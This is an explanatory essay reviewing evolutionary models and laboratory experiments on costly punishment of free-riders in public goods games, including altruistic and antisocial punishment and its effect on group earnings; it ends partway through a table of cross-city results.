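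When free-riders are common, loners outearn them and spread. When loners are common, any two contributors or punishers in the same group earn 32 each, so they spread. If contributors take over, free-riders soon follow and the cycle starts again. If punishers take over, free-riders can't enter until enough contributors have drifted in, which takes a long time. As García and Traulsen explain, punishers are therefore the most common type in the long run, whereas free-riders prevail if everyone has to play.

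The result is a cycle in which punishers last longest but are not evolutionarily stable. This result also depends on people who stay out getting nothing from the fund. That is true of a hunting party that feeds only the hunters, but not of street lighting, which nobody on the street can opt out of. Goods like street lighting are the ones that make free-riding such a problem.

### Punishing only when others will join

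A punisher surrounded by free-riders wastes 6 tokens on fines that change nothing. In a model that Boyd, Gintis and Bowles published in 2010, punishers avoid this by first signalling, at some cost, that they are willing to punish. They then punish only if enough others signal too. The total cost of punishing a free-rider also falls as more people take part. The blogger Dienekes (2010), in *co ordinated punishment and evolution*, compared this to a sheriff's posse. Someone who goes after a gang alone will probably be killed, but in a posse each member runs less risk and the group is more likely to succeed.

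Boyd, Gintis and Bowles concluded that punishers of this kind can spread even when they are rare. How rare they can be depends on how often they meet. Suppose groups of four form at random and two punishers in a group are enough. A punisher then has a partner in 27 percent of groups if punishers make up 10 percent of the population, but in only 3 percent if they make up 1 percent. To spread from 1 percent, punishers must lose very little by signaling, or they must end up together more often than by chance, as relatives do.

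Roberts objects that if everyone can agree to punish, everyone could agree to cooperate, and punishment would be redundant. This seems to overlook that the quorum needs only some of the group, and the rest contribute because of the threat. A more serious difficulty is that someone can falsely signal a willingness to punish, then hang back, saving the cost of the fine while still benefiting from it. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) point out that stable mixtures of punishers and people who only respond to the threat require an honest signal when individuals do the punishing.

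### Paying into a pool

Under pool punishment, players pay a fee into a fund before the game, and the fund then fines offenders. The fee itself can serve as the signal. Sigmund and three colleagues compared pool punishment with peer punishment in a 2010 model.

Peer punishment costs nothing when everybody contributes, but pool punishment requires a fee every round. If the fee is 2 tokens, a population of payers earns 30 each instead of 32. Contributors who don't pay earn 32, so unless they are fined, they displace payers through higher earnings rather than by drift. But the pool can fine them too, because everyone can see who has not paid, even when there are no free-riders. If each payer's fee finances a 6-token fine on every non-payer, a lone contributor who refuses to pay in a group with three payers ends up with 32 − 18 = 14 tokens. Refusing to pay is then never neutral, so drift stops.

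Sigmund and colleagues found that peer punishers win when the pool fines only free-riders, and pool punishers win when it also fines those who don't pay into the pool. The population is then more stable but earns less. People may accept the same trade-off. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) found that most participants chose the pool if it also punished those who left the punishing to others.

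A pool can't start among free-riders any more easily than a lone punisher can, since a single payer would earn 6 tokens while free-riders earn 20. Sigmund and colleagues therefore kept the option to stay out of the game. In their model, the same fee also buys more fines when there are more offenders, which makes the pool quite powerful. Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, limited the pool to spending what its members had paid in, multiplied by some factor, as with the public good itself. In simulated groups of nine, punishers took over only if the pool divided its money between fining free-riders and fining people who hadn't paid into it, without putting nearly all of it into either.

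### Punishment that pays for itself

Most of these models treat punishing as a sacrifice because their free-riders never react to a fine, though real free-riders often do. Krasnow and colleagues note that Boyd and Richerson's 1992 paper included a version in which punished free-riders start to contribute. If punishers recover their costs through these contributions, the population settles into a stable mixture of punishers, contributors and free-riders.

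In the repeated four-player game, spending a token on a fine can bring the punisher 2 tokens back, but a player does better still if somebody else pays for the fine. Roberts derived a formula for the resulting mixture of types, which gives one half punishers in this example. Punishers can spread when rare in this game, and second-order free-riders reduce their numbers without eliminating them.

Krasnow and colleagues obtained similar results in simulations of 10,000 generations with groups of 5 to 25. Individuals punished with a probability that could evolve, remembered who had punished them, and could contribute when that person was present. Punishment and cooperation both evolved without competition between groups. These models require that people meet again, so they explain punishment among strangers only as a habit carried over from lasting relationships. Neither Roberts nor Krasnow and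 colleagues let anyone punish a contributor.

### When free-riders and loners can punish too

Most of the models so far share this omission. A model can prove that punishers would spread if its assumptions held, but not that those assumptions held for our ancestors. Since several mechanisms produce cooperation, we also can't tell which one was at work from the fact that people cooperate. Experiments are needed to test whether people pass on punishing in the way the cultural models assume. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, studied this with successive groups of ten students who handed down written advice. A model's conclusions also cover only the strategies that the modeller included. In the optional game, for example, two of the three types who take part are contributors of some kind, which favours cooperation before selection starts.

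David Rand and Martin Nowak added the missing strategies in 2011. In their model, a player can contribute, free-ride or stay out, and can punish or spare each of these three types of player, which makes 24 strategies. With all 24 available, punishment no longer increased cooperation, and antisocial punishment, the punishment of people who contribute, became common.

Topaz (2026), reviewing the result in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, notes that most punishment of contributors comes from loners. The optional game offers a way out of universal free-riding because contributors can spread among loners. But suppose two contributors meet in a group with two loners, each of whom takes 6 tokens from everyone who contributes. Each contributor earns 32 − 12 = 20 tokens, less than the 24 that loners earn in groups where nobody contributes. Cooperation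 can't get started, and a population that leaves universal free-riding ends up with everyone abstaining.

García and Traulsen reply that the result depends on whether loners take part in punishment. Someone who stays at home while others hunt can't see who did their share, so it makes sense to assume that loners neither punish nor are punished. That leaves nine strategies, including free-riders who punish contributors. When differences in earnings strongly affect who copies whom, the original result returns, with as much cooperation as in the four-strategy version. This is a good reply for hunting parties, but it is less convincing for a village where people who refuse to join a project can still make trouble for those who do.

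Their 2019 model applies the same challenge to punishment pools. Players can pay for a pool that fines free-riders, a pool that fines contributors (the antisocial pool), both or neither. When players must decide whether to contribute without seeing which pools exist, adding the antisocial pool cuts cooperation by about six percentage points. Few players ever support this pool, but its brief appearances help free-riders take over.

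The outcome changes when players can see the pools and respond to them. The population then settles into a mixture of supporters, who pay for the pool that fines free-riders, and opportunists, who contribute only when that pool exists. García and Traulsen use groups of five, contributions of 1 that the fund triples, and a fee of 0.7. A supporter gains 2 from cooperation and pays the fee, which leaves 1.3. An opportunist gains 2 if at least one of the other four players is a supporter, and nothing otherwise. If x is the share of opportunists, the two types earn the same when

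2(1 − x⁴) = 1.3

This gives x = 0.77. The 23 percent who are supporters are enough for a pool to exist in 73 percent of groups. If supporters become rarer, opportunists are more often in groups without a pool and earn less, so the share of supporters rises again. Second-order free-riding therefore limits the number of supporters without driving them out, even with no loners in the model. Everyone gains 1.3 on average, compared with 2 under full cooperation without fees. García and Traulsen also assume that a pool, once it exists, works as intended, without corruption.

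Salahshour lets antisocial pools compete without giving players any information about them. When fines are effective, free-riders who punish contributors take over if the fund multiplies contributions by a small factor, and contributors who punish free-riders take over if the factor is large. However, the simulations began with a random mixture of all the strategies, so they do not show that punishers could enter a population where everyone free-rides.

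Topaz's own model shows that a little antisocial behaviour can undo enforcement. The model has three types of people, those who defend democratic institutions, those who undermine them, and a public that ignores the violations but penalises anyone who confronts the violators. Defenders beat violators in a direct contest. But when the public can spread only at the defenders' expense, the three types can displace one another in an endless cycle, and if the public can also spread among violators, the defenders may disappear. Topaz acknowledges that nobody has directly tested whether the people who excuse violations also resent confrontation.

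### Free-riders as a shield, and returns that grow

In the three-strategy model, contributors replace punishers by chance when there is nobody left to punish. Sasaki and Uchida (2025), in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, found a case in which free-riders never disappear, which prevents this. Their model is a helping game between random pairs, in which one person can give up some payoff to raise the other's by more. Everyone has a good or a bad reputation. Punishers help people with good reputations and fine people with bad ones. After someone helps them, they also help the next person they meet, whoever that is.

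In this model, helping someone with a bad reputation can damage the helper's own reputation. As long as some free-riders remain, people who help everybody keep damaging their reputations this way, and punishers fine them. If free-riders vanished, these indiscriminate helpers would be indistinguishable from punishers and could spread by drift. Free-riders and punishers can therefore coexist in a stable mixture that also keeps out antisocial punishers. Without fines, conditional helpers make up (b − 2c)/(b − c) of the mixture, where b is the benefit of help and c its cost, which is two thirds when help is worth four times its cost. Fines raise this share. They also raise average earnings, despite the cost of punishing, if they cost the punisher little enough relative to the harm they do and help is valuable enough.

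Punishers still have to pass a tipping point before this mixture can form, so the problem of how punishment gets started remains. The model also assumes that people make no errors and agree on everyone's reputation, and judging a reputation requires remembering whether the person had just received help. Sasaki and Uchida list errors, private opinions and public goods games among the extensions still to study. In a larger group, where many acts happen at once and people see only some of them, it is unclear whether free-riders would still make it possible to identify indiscriminate helpers.

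Other modellers have changed the public good instead of the punishers. In the models so far, each contributed token has been worth the same, but some projects pay off far more when many people join. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing returns to scale*, give the example of hunters surrounding an area. Twice as many hunters can form a ring twice as long, which encloses four times the area. In their simulations, the fund's total return grew with the number of contributors raised to some power. With a power of 1, the ordinary game, punishers never established themselves. At about 1.2 they drew level with free-riders, and at 1.8 they dominated the population. The cost of imposing a fine stayed the same while everyone's earnings grew, so the second-order free-riders' advantage became too small to matter much compared with chance.

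In *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (July 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues let the return vary in any way with the number of contributors. They assumed weak selection, meaning that earnings only slightly influence whom people copy. Under this assumption, only the return in a group where everyone contributes affects which strategies do well. In a mixed group, contributors and free-riders receive equal shares of the fund, and these shares cancel out over all possible mixtures of the population. The fund benefits contributors alone only in groups without free-riders.

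Under their formulas, punishers in the four-player example, with a population of 100 and the same 6-token fine at a cost of 2, make up more than a third of the population in the long run only if the fund multiplies full contributions by at least 2.9. A third is the share each of the three strategies would have by pure chance. The multiplier in the example is 1.6, and at that level punishers would pass a third only if each took just over 12 tokens from each free-rider, at a cost of just over 4. In a large population, a fine of that size lowers the tipping point to one half. Contributors who never punish would need a multiplier above 4.1 to pass a third, but then each player gets back more than one token for every token given, so there is no dilemma.

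Weak selection keeps each strategy's share close to one third, so a strategy that does better than chance may be only slightly more common than the others. Wang and colleagues also leave the analysis of group earnings for later work, cautioning that the most cooperative outcome may not have the highest earnings, because someone has to pay for the punishment.

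## Laboratory tests of whether people pay to punish free-riders

A selfish player never pays to fine a free-rider they will not meet again, but an enforcer in Fehr and Schmidt's model sometimes does. To test how people behave, Fehr and Gächter added a punishment stage to their four-player game. They ran it at the University of Zurich in early 1996 with 112 students, none studying economics, and published the results in 2000.

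### Ten rounds with fines and ten without

Every student played ten rounds with the punishment stage and ten without it. Forty of them played as partners, in ten fixed groups, and 72 as strangers, whose groups changed every round. Some sessions began with punishment and others without it, and during the first ten rounds the students didn't know that another ten would follow.

In the punishment stage, players could assign up to ten points to each of the other three. Each point reduced the recipient's first-stage earnings by 10 percent. The cost of assigning points rose faster than the number assigned.

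| Points given to one player | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost to the punisher, in tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 30 |
| Loss to a lone free-rider who earned 44 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 13.2 | 22 | 30.8 | 44 |

The punishment ratio therefore fell from 4.4:1 for one point to about 1.5:1 for ten. Three points were enough to cancel the 12 tokens that a lone free-rider gained. One contributor would pay 4 tokens to assign all three, but three contributors assigning one each would pay only 3 in total.

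Fehr and Gächter also hid players' identities. The screen listed the others' contributions in a new random order each round, so even partners couldn't track one person's behaviour across rounds or fine anyone for earlier behaviour. Players learned how many points they had received in total, but not who had assigned them or how many anyone else had received.

The possibility of punishment raised contributions a great deal under both kinds of matching.

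| Average contribution out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strangers, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5 percent of the partners gave everything, while 53 percent of the same people gave nothing in the last round without it. In one group, all four members gave nothing in the last round without punishment and 20 tokens each in the last round with it. Two of the ten groups gave much less even when they could punish, ending at average contributions of 13.5 and 10.5 tokens.

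Strangers gave more when they could punish, but they never settled on a common amount. Their most common contribution in the last round was 15 tokens, chosen by only 14 percent of them. Fehr and Gächter suggest that partners found it easier to form accurate expectations because they had a shared history. That would also explain why partners gave 6 tokens more than strangers in round ten, even though both groups then faced the same game, with no later rounds to influence.

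Contributions also jumped as soon as punishment became possible. Strangers who started without fines were giving about 2 tokens by round ten, but their contributions rose immediately once punishment was introduced and reached 13 tokens by the end. All six partner groups that played in this order gave more in their first round with punishment than in the first round of the whole session. Nobody had yet been fined, so the players must have expected fines. People who learn only from their own past earnings could not have reacted so quickly. When the order was reversed, contributions dropped just as abruptly once fines were removed.

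Players were right to expect fines for giving less than others. Among partners, players who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which cut their earnings for that round by about two thirds. Each token of shortfall added about 0.42 points among partners and 0.24 among strangers. Giving more than the average had no systematic effect on fines, though a few high contributors also received points.

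Most players who were fined after giving less than their full endowment gave more in the next round. Among partners, 89 percent did, by an average of 4.6 tokens, and among strangers, 78 percent did, by an average of 3.8. Some of these increases might have happened without the fines, since a player who has just given unusually little is likely to give more next time.

### Fines on people the punisher will not meet again

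Partners may fine a free-rider only to increase their own later earnings, because the free-rider will still be in the group next round. Strangers have less to gain, since they are very unlikely to meet the same three people in the next round.

But to benefit, a punisher needs to meet only the free-rider again, not all three groupmates. In a session of 24 people, the chance of that was 3 in 23, or 13 percent, in each later round. If a fine leads a free-rider to give 3.8 tokens more, each member of the free-rider's next group gains 1.5 tokens, so the punisher can expect about 0.2 tokens in each later round in which the effect lasts. In round one, with nine rounds to go, a lasting effect would be worth about 1.8 tokens, while a single punishment point cost 1. This estimate is generous, because the 3.8 tokens were a response to all the points a player received and the effect probably faded. Still,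 a selfish motive was possible even among strangers.

Fehr and Gächter ran two more sessions in which 48 students played six rounds with punishment and six without, and nobody met the same person twice within either set. Contributions were slightly lower than among the ordinary strangers, who could meet again, but not significantly so. Players fined each other as heavily as before for shortfalls in contributions, even in the last round.

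In 2002 they published a larger version of the experiment, with 240 students. Each token spent on a fine now took 3 tokens from the recipient. Over six rounds, 84 percent of the students punished somebody at least once, and 34 percent did so more than five times. About three quarters of the fines went from players who had given more than average to players who had given less. Roughly three quarters of the players gave 5 tokens or fewer in the last round without fines, and roughly three quarters gave 15 or more in the last round with fines.

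When players never meet twice, punishers get no direct return from punishing. If a fine leads a free-rider to give more in the next round, the gain goes to a new group that never includes the punisher.

Fehr and Gächter called this altruistic punishment, meaning that people punish even though it costs them something and brings them no material gain. The social theorist Jon Elster (2005) notes that it is altruistic at least in its consequences, because if A fines B, then B may behave better towards C. The definition covers who pays and who benefits but not why people punish, so someone who punishes out of pure spite could fit it.

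Other experimenters have found similar proportions of punishers. *Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?* (2003), by Anderson and Putterman, describes five-round games in which 216 American students never met the same person twice. Sixty-eight percent of the students paid to punish at least once, though they did so on only 27 percent of the occasions when they could have. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, 83 of 116 participants (72 percent) paid to punish at least once. Those who gave more than their co-players' average punished about two and a half times as much as those who gave less, and received less than a third as much punishment.

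### Anger and the price of a fine

Fehr and Gächter thought anger was the likely motive. They asked 33 other students to imagine that they had given 16 francs to the project, that two group members had given 14 and 18, and that the fourth had given only 2. The students then rated how angry they would feel if they ran into the fourth member, and their anger averaged 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. When they imagined that they had given 5 francs and the two others 3 and 7, while the fourth still gave 2, the average was 3.8. Students who imagined being the free-rider expected the others to be angrier than this, with averages of 6.3 in the first case and 4.2 in the second.

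Anger therefore depended on the gap between the free-rider and the rest, as fines did. People who know that free-riding makes others angry have a reason to give more before anyone fines them, which fits the jump in contributions. But these students described their feelings about an imagined scene and never had to pay to act on them. They were also asked only about anger and annoyance, so the study could not have measured envy of the free-rider's higher earnings, which would also grow with the gap.

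Anger might also lead people to punish without thinking about the cost. Anderson and Putterman tested this against the alternative that people treat punishment like any other good and buy less of it when it costs more. Their students played in groups of three with a = 0.6 and an endowment of 10 experimental dollars. In each round, the computer gave every player a random price, between nothing and $1.20, for taking one dollar from a groupmate. The other players could not see this price. Because the prices were random, they did not depend on how angry a player was or how much the groupmates had given.

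| Price of taking $1 from a groupmate | Average amount taken from each groupmate | Average amount spent per groupmate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | over $3 | $0 |
| $0.05 | $1.95 | $0.10 |
| $0.10 | $1.62 | $0.16 |
| $0.60 | $0.49 | $0.29 |
| $1.20 | $0.38 | $0.46 |

People bought less punishment when it cost more. When the price rose from 40 to 90 cents, a player who had given two dollars less than the others' average could expect to lose 20 cents instead of 40. But when the price rose twelvefold, from 10 cents to $1.20, the amount taken fell by only about three quarters, so players were willing to spend nearly three times as much on punishing.

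Even when punishment was free, players aimed it mainly at free-riders, so they were probably not punishing just to have something to do.

### Evening out earnings

Fining a free-rider punishes a bad act and can also narrow a gap in earnings, but only the gap matters in the Fehr–Schmidt model. The two motives can be separated at the highest price in Anderson and Putterman's experiment, where punishers paid $1.20 for each dollar they took from a groupmate. Each purchase put the punisher further behind the free-rider, so someone who cared only about money and equality would buy nothing. Players still took an average of 38 cents from each groupmate at that price.

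Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment also fits the model poorly. At a ratio of 3 to 1, the model predicts cooperation in only about a fifth of groups, but the strangers in the experiment contributed far more than this would suggest.

Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono (2026), in *Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment*, reduced inequality in some groups before anyone could punish. In their preregistered experiment, 320 participants in Nice played a single round in groups of four. In half of the groups everyone started with 240 units, and in the other half the members started with 43, 146, 251 and 520. The fund multiplied contributions by 1.5. Half of the groups of each kind then paid a tax that took the same share of everyone's earnings, and shared the proceeds equally. All participants then received 60 more units, which they could keep or spend on punishment, with each unit spent taking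 3 from a groupmate.

The participants contributed before they knew there would be a punishment stage, and they never played again, so nobody could have punished to get larger contributions from a groupmate later. If they punished because they disliked unequal earnings, they should have punished less after the tax.

Overall, fines on players who had given less than average were about the same with and without the tax, whether or not the starting amounts were equal. A questionnaire about dividing money between oneself and another person did not help predict who would punish. Among participants who cared about others' earnings at all, those who leaned more towards equality punished slightly less, the opposite of what Andersson and colleagues had predicted. Punishing was, however, correlated with a person's self-reported tendency to repay bad treatment.

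An unplanned analysis gave a different result for one case. When the starting amounts were unequal and there was no tax, below-average contributors received about 3.1 more punishment units for each additional 100 units they earned. After the tax the figure was 0.7, statistically indistinguishable from zero. So some people may punish the rich for being rich when the differences are very large.

The main result is only moderately strong evidence against a dislike of inequality as the motive for punishment. The experiment could not detect effects smaller than small-to-medium size. The tax also narrowed the earnings gaps without closing them, so people who dislike inequality still had a reason to punish. Together with the purchases at $1.20, though, the result suggests that most fines in these games are a response to what the free-rider did more than to the free-rider's higher earnings.

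### Fines that nobody sees until the end

Two other explanations don't involve a taste for punishing. A punisher with nothing to gain personally might still want to teach a free-rider to contribute, which would benefit the free-rider's later groupmates. Or people might punish out of habit. In ordinary life people nearly always meet again, so punishing a free-rider often benefits the punisher, and players may fail to adjust to a laboratory where it doesn't.

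Both explanations depend on the free-rider finding out about the fine in time to change. Fudenberg and Pathak (2010), in *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, removed this condition. They had 132 students in Boston play Fehr and Gächter's game among strangers for ten rounds at a time, at a punishment ratio of 3 to 1. In two sessions, players saw after each round how much they had lost to fines. In the other four, they learned only their total loss to fines, after round ten.

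The share of players who punished in a given round was about 13 percentage points higher when fines were hidden than when they were visible. If people punished to change behaviour, they should have punished less when fines were hidden. Players also reacted more strongly to free-riding when fines were hidden. Somebody who gave 10 tokens less than the others' average lost about 6.6 tokens to hidden fines, compared with 3 to visible ones. Nearly a third of the players in the sessions with hidden fines were still punishing in the last round.

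Contributions were also higher when fines were hidden, at 60 to 65 percent of the endowment compared with 35 to 45 percent when they were visible. This difference calls for some caution because it was present from the first round, only two sessions had visible fines, and a session with hidden fines held on the same day as one of these had similarly low contributions. Fudenberg and Pathak had no explanation for why hiding fines should increase punishment. It is safer to conclude only that hiding fines did not reduce punishment.

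The result counts against the idea that people punish because they mistake a one-off encounter for a lasting relationship, since that mistake should be harder to make when the fine can't influence anyone during the game. It also counts against the idea that they punish to benefit later groupmates. So does Anderson and Putterman's finding that players punished no less in their fifth and final round, when there were no later groupmates to help. A punisher could still hope that learning of the fine at the end would make the free-rider behave better outside the laboratory.

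The experiment cannot rule out a deeper kind of habit, in which lasting relationships or evolution have led people to feel angry at free-riders, so that they feel real anger even when punishing cannot benefit them. The models of Roberts and of Krasnow and colleagues would explain punishment among strangers this way. This explanation is compatible with everything in this section, since the experiments test whether people have a taste for punishing and not where it comes from.

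Contributions held up even though players had not seen a single fine. They behaved as if free-riding would be expensive, which it was. However, the threat seems to work only if people believe that others will carry it out. Sousa (2010), in *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement*, found that the possibility of punishment failed to promote cooperation when fines were unlikely to take effect and free-riders often got away with it. In Boston the fines always took effect, but players learned of them late.

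### Cheap fines and an obvious button

Punishing in these experiments cost very little. A token was worth 5 Swiss centimes in Zurich and 3 US cents in Boston, so taking 12 tokens from a free-rider in Boston cost the punisher 12 cents. Anderson and Putterman's experimental dollar was worth 25 cents, and their highest price was 30 cents for each experimental dollar taken. People buy less punishment as the price rises, but the experiment measured how much less only within this range, so we can't assume that 68 percent of people would punish a stranger if it cost them a day's wages.

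The set-up also encourages punishment. After contributing, players see a screen whose only purpose is to let them take money from one another. They can't complain to the free-rider, reward a contributor or leave. Fehr and Gächter point out that nobody can assign fewer than zero points, so every random mistake counts as punishment. Andersson and colleagues also gave players extra money for the punishment stage. These features probably raise the number of people who punish at least once, but it is harder to see how they would make fines grow with the shortfall in contributions and shrink as the price of punishing rises. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what triggers punishment than of how common it is.

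Anonymity lets experimenters draw conclusions about motives, because a player whom nobody can identify has no reputation to gain by punishing. But it also protects punishers from retaliation by the person they punished. In public, people may be least willing to confront the worst offenders. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016) staged norm violations in public for *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*. They found that people did not punish serious violations more than minor ones, and that worries about retaliation grew with the severity of the violation.

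## Laboratory tests of what punishment costs the group

Fines raise contributions, but the experimenter keeps both the tokens that a player spends on punishing and the tokens that the punished player loses. A group can therefore contribute more and still earn less.

In the four-player example, a group earns 80 tokens if nobody contributes, and each token put into the fund adds 0.6. At a punishment ratio of 3 to 1, each token spent on a fine subtracts 4, because the punisher loses 1 and the recipient loses 3. If C is the total contributed in a round and S the total spent on punishing,

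group earnings = 80 + 0.6C − 4S

Each token spent on punishing must therefore bring in about 6.7 extra tokens of contributions (4 divided by 0.6) for the group to break even. Players impose fines after contributing, so the extra tokens must come from later rounds or from players who give more because they expect to be fined if they don't.

Suppose a contributor spends 4 tokens to take 12 from a free-rider, which costs the group 16. If the free-rider then gives 20 tokens every round, the group gains 12 a round and is ahead after two rounds. If the free-rider gives only 4 tokens more, which is about what fined players added in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, the group gains 2.4 a round and needs seven rounds to get ahead.

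### The punishment ratio

A higher ratio ought to help, because the punisher pays less for the same fine.

| Punishment ratio | Cost to the punisher of a 12-token fine | Total loss to the group | Extra contributions needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1 | 12 | 24 | 40 |
| 3 to 1 | 4 | 16 | 26.7 |
| 5 to 1 | 2.4 | 14.4 | 24 |

But the ratio also affects how many fines players impose. Egas and Riedl (2008), in *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, varied what a fine cost the punisher and what it took from the recipient. Players kept up their contributions only when punishing was cheap and fines were heavy. They found that the effect on cooperation depended on one variable, the amount of free-riding players left unpunished. Yet earnings were lowest where punishment sustained cooperation, because the fines destroyed more money than the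 extra contributions created.

Both findings probably have the same cause. People buy more punishment when it is cheap, as Anderson and Putterman found, and frequent heavy fines both deter free-riding and destroy a lot of money. *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks* (2019) compared five versions of the game and found that players responded to their groupmates' contributions in all of them. The cost and impact of fines determined how far this influence spread and how long it lasted, and cooperation spread most when fines were heavy and cheap to impose.

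*Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) cites four early experiments in which punishment lowered average earnings, three in which it made no significant difference and one in which it raised them. In that last experiment, a ratio of 4 to 1 was also more effective than the other ratios tested, so Dreber and colleagues used it in their own.

### A repeated game for two

Dreber and colleagues had 104 students in Boston play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, which is essentially a public goods game for two. In each round, a player could cooperate by paying 1 unit to give the other 2 (or 3, in another version), or defect by taking 1 unit from the other. In some sessions, players had a third option of paying 1 unit to make the other lose 4. After every round there was a 75 percent chance of another, and when a game ended, the computer paired the players with new partners.

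Cooperating adds 1 unit to the pair's joint earnings, or 2 in the more generous version. Defecting only moves a unit from one player to the other, and punishing destroys 5 units. Average earnings can therefore be calculated from how often players chose each move.

| Version | Cooperate | Punish | Average earnings per player per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partner receives 2, no punishment | 21.2% | – | 0.21 |
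| Partner receives 2, punishment possible | 52.4% | 7.6% | 0.14 |
| Partner receives 3, no punishment | 43.0% | – | 0.86 |
| Partner receives 3, punishment possible | 59.7% | 5.8% | 0.90 |

In the first version, cooperation more than doubled, but punishing on one move in thirteen was enough to cancel the gain in earnings. Dreber and colleagues found no significant difference in average earnings with and without punishment in either version. But they ran each of the four conditions in a single session of about 26 people, so one unusually friendly or hostile session could have shifted these averages.

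Their better-known result compares people within the same session. The students who punished most earned least, and in the first version the five highest earners never punished at all. Some of this gap arises because a punisher pays a unit and also gives up the unit that defecting would have earned. The high earners might also have happened to meet cooperative partners. To check this, Dreber and colleagues looked at how players responded when a partner had just defected. Those who tended to punish earned less than those who defected in return.

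This result doesn't carry over directly to larger groups, because a player in a pair can respond more cheaply by refusing to cooperate, which saves money and hurts only the defector. In a larger group, refusing also hurts the other contributors. As Roberts puts it, reciprocity breaks down among more than two players, which is when fines become useful.

In other ways, though, punishment should work better in a pair, because the punisher doesn't have to share the benefit with onlookers. In the first version, a partner who switches from defecting to cooperating earns the punisher 3 units a round, and on average three more rounds follow, so a fine that worked would bring in about 9 units, far more than it cost. But fines usually didn't restore cooperation, and sometimes the partner punished back.

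Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, suspected that such results came from pairing players of equal power, so they matched strong players with weak ones. Defectors were still most likely to start cooperating when their partner cooperated. Punishment added no further benefit, and in some circumstances it made the punished partner more likely to defect and retaliate. Retaliation seems to be the two-player finding most relevant to groups, since most group experiments hide who imposed each fine, which makes retaliation difficult.

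### Ten rounds or fifty

Dreber and colleagues accepted that punishment might raise earnings in longer experiments. There is good reason to expect this, because players give about half of their endowment at the start even without fines, so fines can't raise contributions much at first. By the tenth round, punishment was adding 15 tokens to the average contribution in Fehr and Gächter's partner groups, which is worth 9 tokens a round to each player before subtracting fines. Fines also become rarer as people contribute more. A ten-round experiment thus includes most of the costs of punishment but may miss most of the gains.

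In a 2008 study, Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton had fixed groups play 10 or 50 rounds, with or without punishment. In the 50-round games, groups that could punish earned much more than groups that couldn't. Bryner attributes the difference to higher contributions and fewer fines in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, a news report for Live Science. Gächter told Bryner that free-riders learn there are punishers in the group, so the threat is enough and people rarely have to carry it out.

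The threat of punishment weakened as the game neared its end, as game theory would predict. According to National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, earnings dropped sharply in round 50, when some players tried free-riding and others punished without fear of the consequences. Gächter responded that real relationships seldom end on a date everyone knows in advance.

This experiment is the strongest laboratory evidence that punishing free-riders can leave a group better off, and it shows that ten-round experiments can understate the benefits of punishment. However, Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2015) point out that it restricted the punishment strategies available to players. If players can pursue feuds, the group may never reach the period when fines become rare.

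### When fines reduce what players can give

In these experiments everyone gets a fresh endowment each round, regardless of the last round's fines. But a hunter beaten by the others for staying at home may be too weak to hunt the next day. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017), in *The effects of punishment in dynamic public-good games*, let such losses carry over between rounds in a 20-round game for groups of four. Each player started with 20 tokens, and each later endowment was what the player held at the end of the previous round plus 2 tokens. The fund still multiplied contributions by 1.6. A 12-token fine cost the punisher 4.9 tokens, and larger fines were disproportionately expensive.

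Losses compound in this game. If everyone contributes everything, the group's tokens multiply by 1.6 each round, so a token destroyed in round one would have become about 10.5 tokens after five rounds. A fine that destroys 16 tokens at the start leaves such a group with about 168 fewer tokens by then. Letting someone free-ride also leaves the group poorer, because the tokens that person holds back don't grow.

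Rockenbach and Wolff compared nine groups that could punish with nine that couldn't. Average final wealth did not differ significantly. Players who could punish contributed a slightly larger share of what they had, but the fines used up the gain. One group with punishment contributed well above the average for groups without it for most of the game, but still ended about as poor as the second-poorest of those groups. Another group with punishment hardly fined anyone until the last two rounds and did about as well as the median group without punishment.

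First-round contributions didn't predict a group's final wealth when punishment was allowed, although groups that gave more in the first round ended up richer without it. Groups with punishment ended up poorer where someone responded to a fine by fining the punisher in round two or three, but with only nine groups the difference falls just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.063). This retaliation was more common in groups where all the high contributors had punished in the first round. Fined players raised their contributions in the other groups, but the response to a fine of a given size was only about a third as large in the groups that had punished heavily from the start.

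Rockenbach and Wolff conclude that groups need a shared understanding of when and how much to punish. This fits their data, but they did not assign groups to be patient or harsh. The groups that punished early didn't differ noticeably in their first contributions, but they may have contained more people who were quick to anger. That would explain the early fines, the retaliation and the low earnings even if shared norms played no role.

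### Fines on people who contribute

Fining a contributor destroys as much as fining a free-rider and gives the contributor a reason to contribute less. This antisocial punishment was so rare in Zurich and Boston that researchers gave it little attention. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter then ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). Fixed groups played the game from the four-player example for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Each unit spent on punishment took three from its target.

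The formula for group earnings gives how much players in each city could spend on fines before punishment left them worse off. The first two columns show average contributions in half of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Gain per player per round, before fines | Spending on fines that would cancel the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
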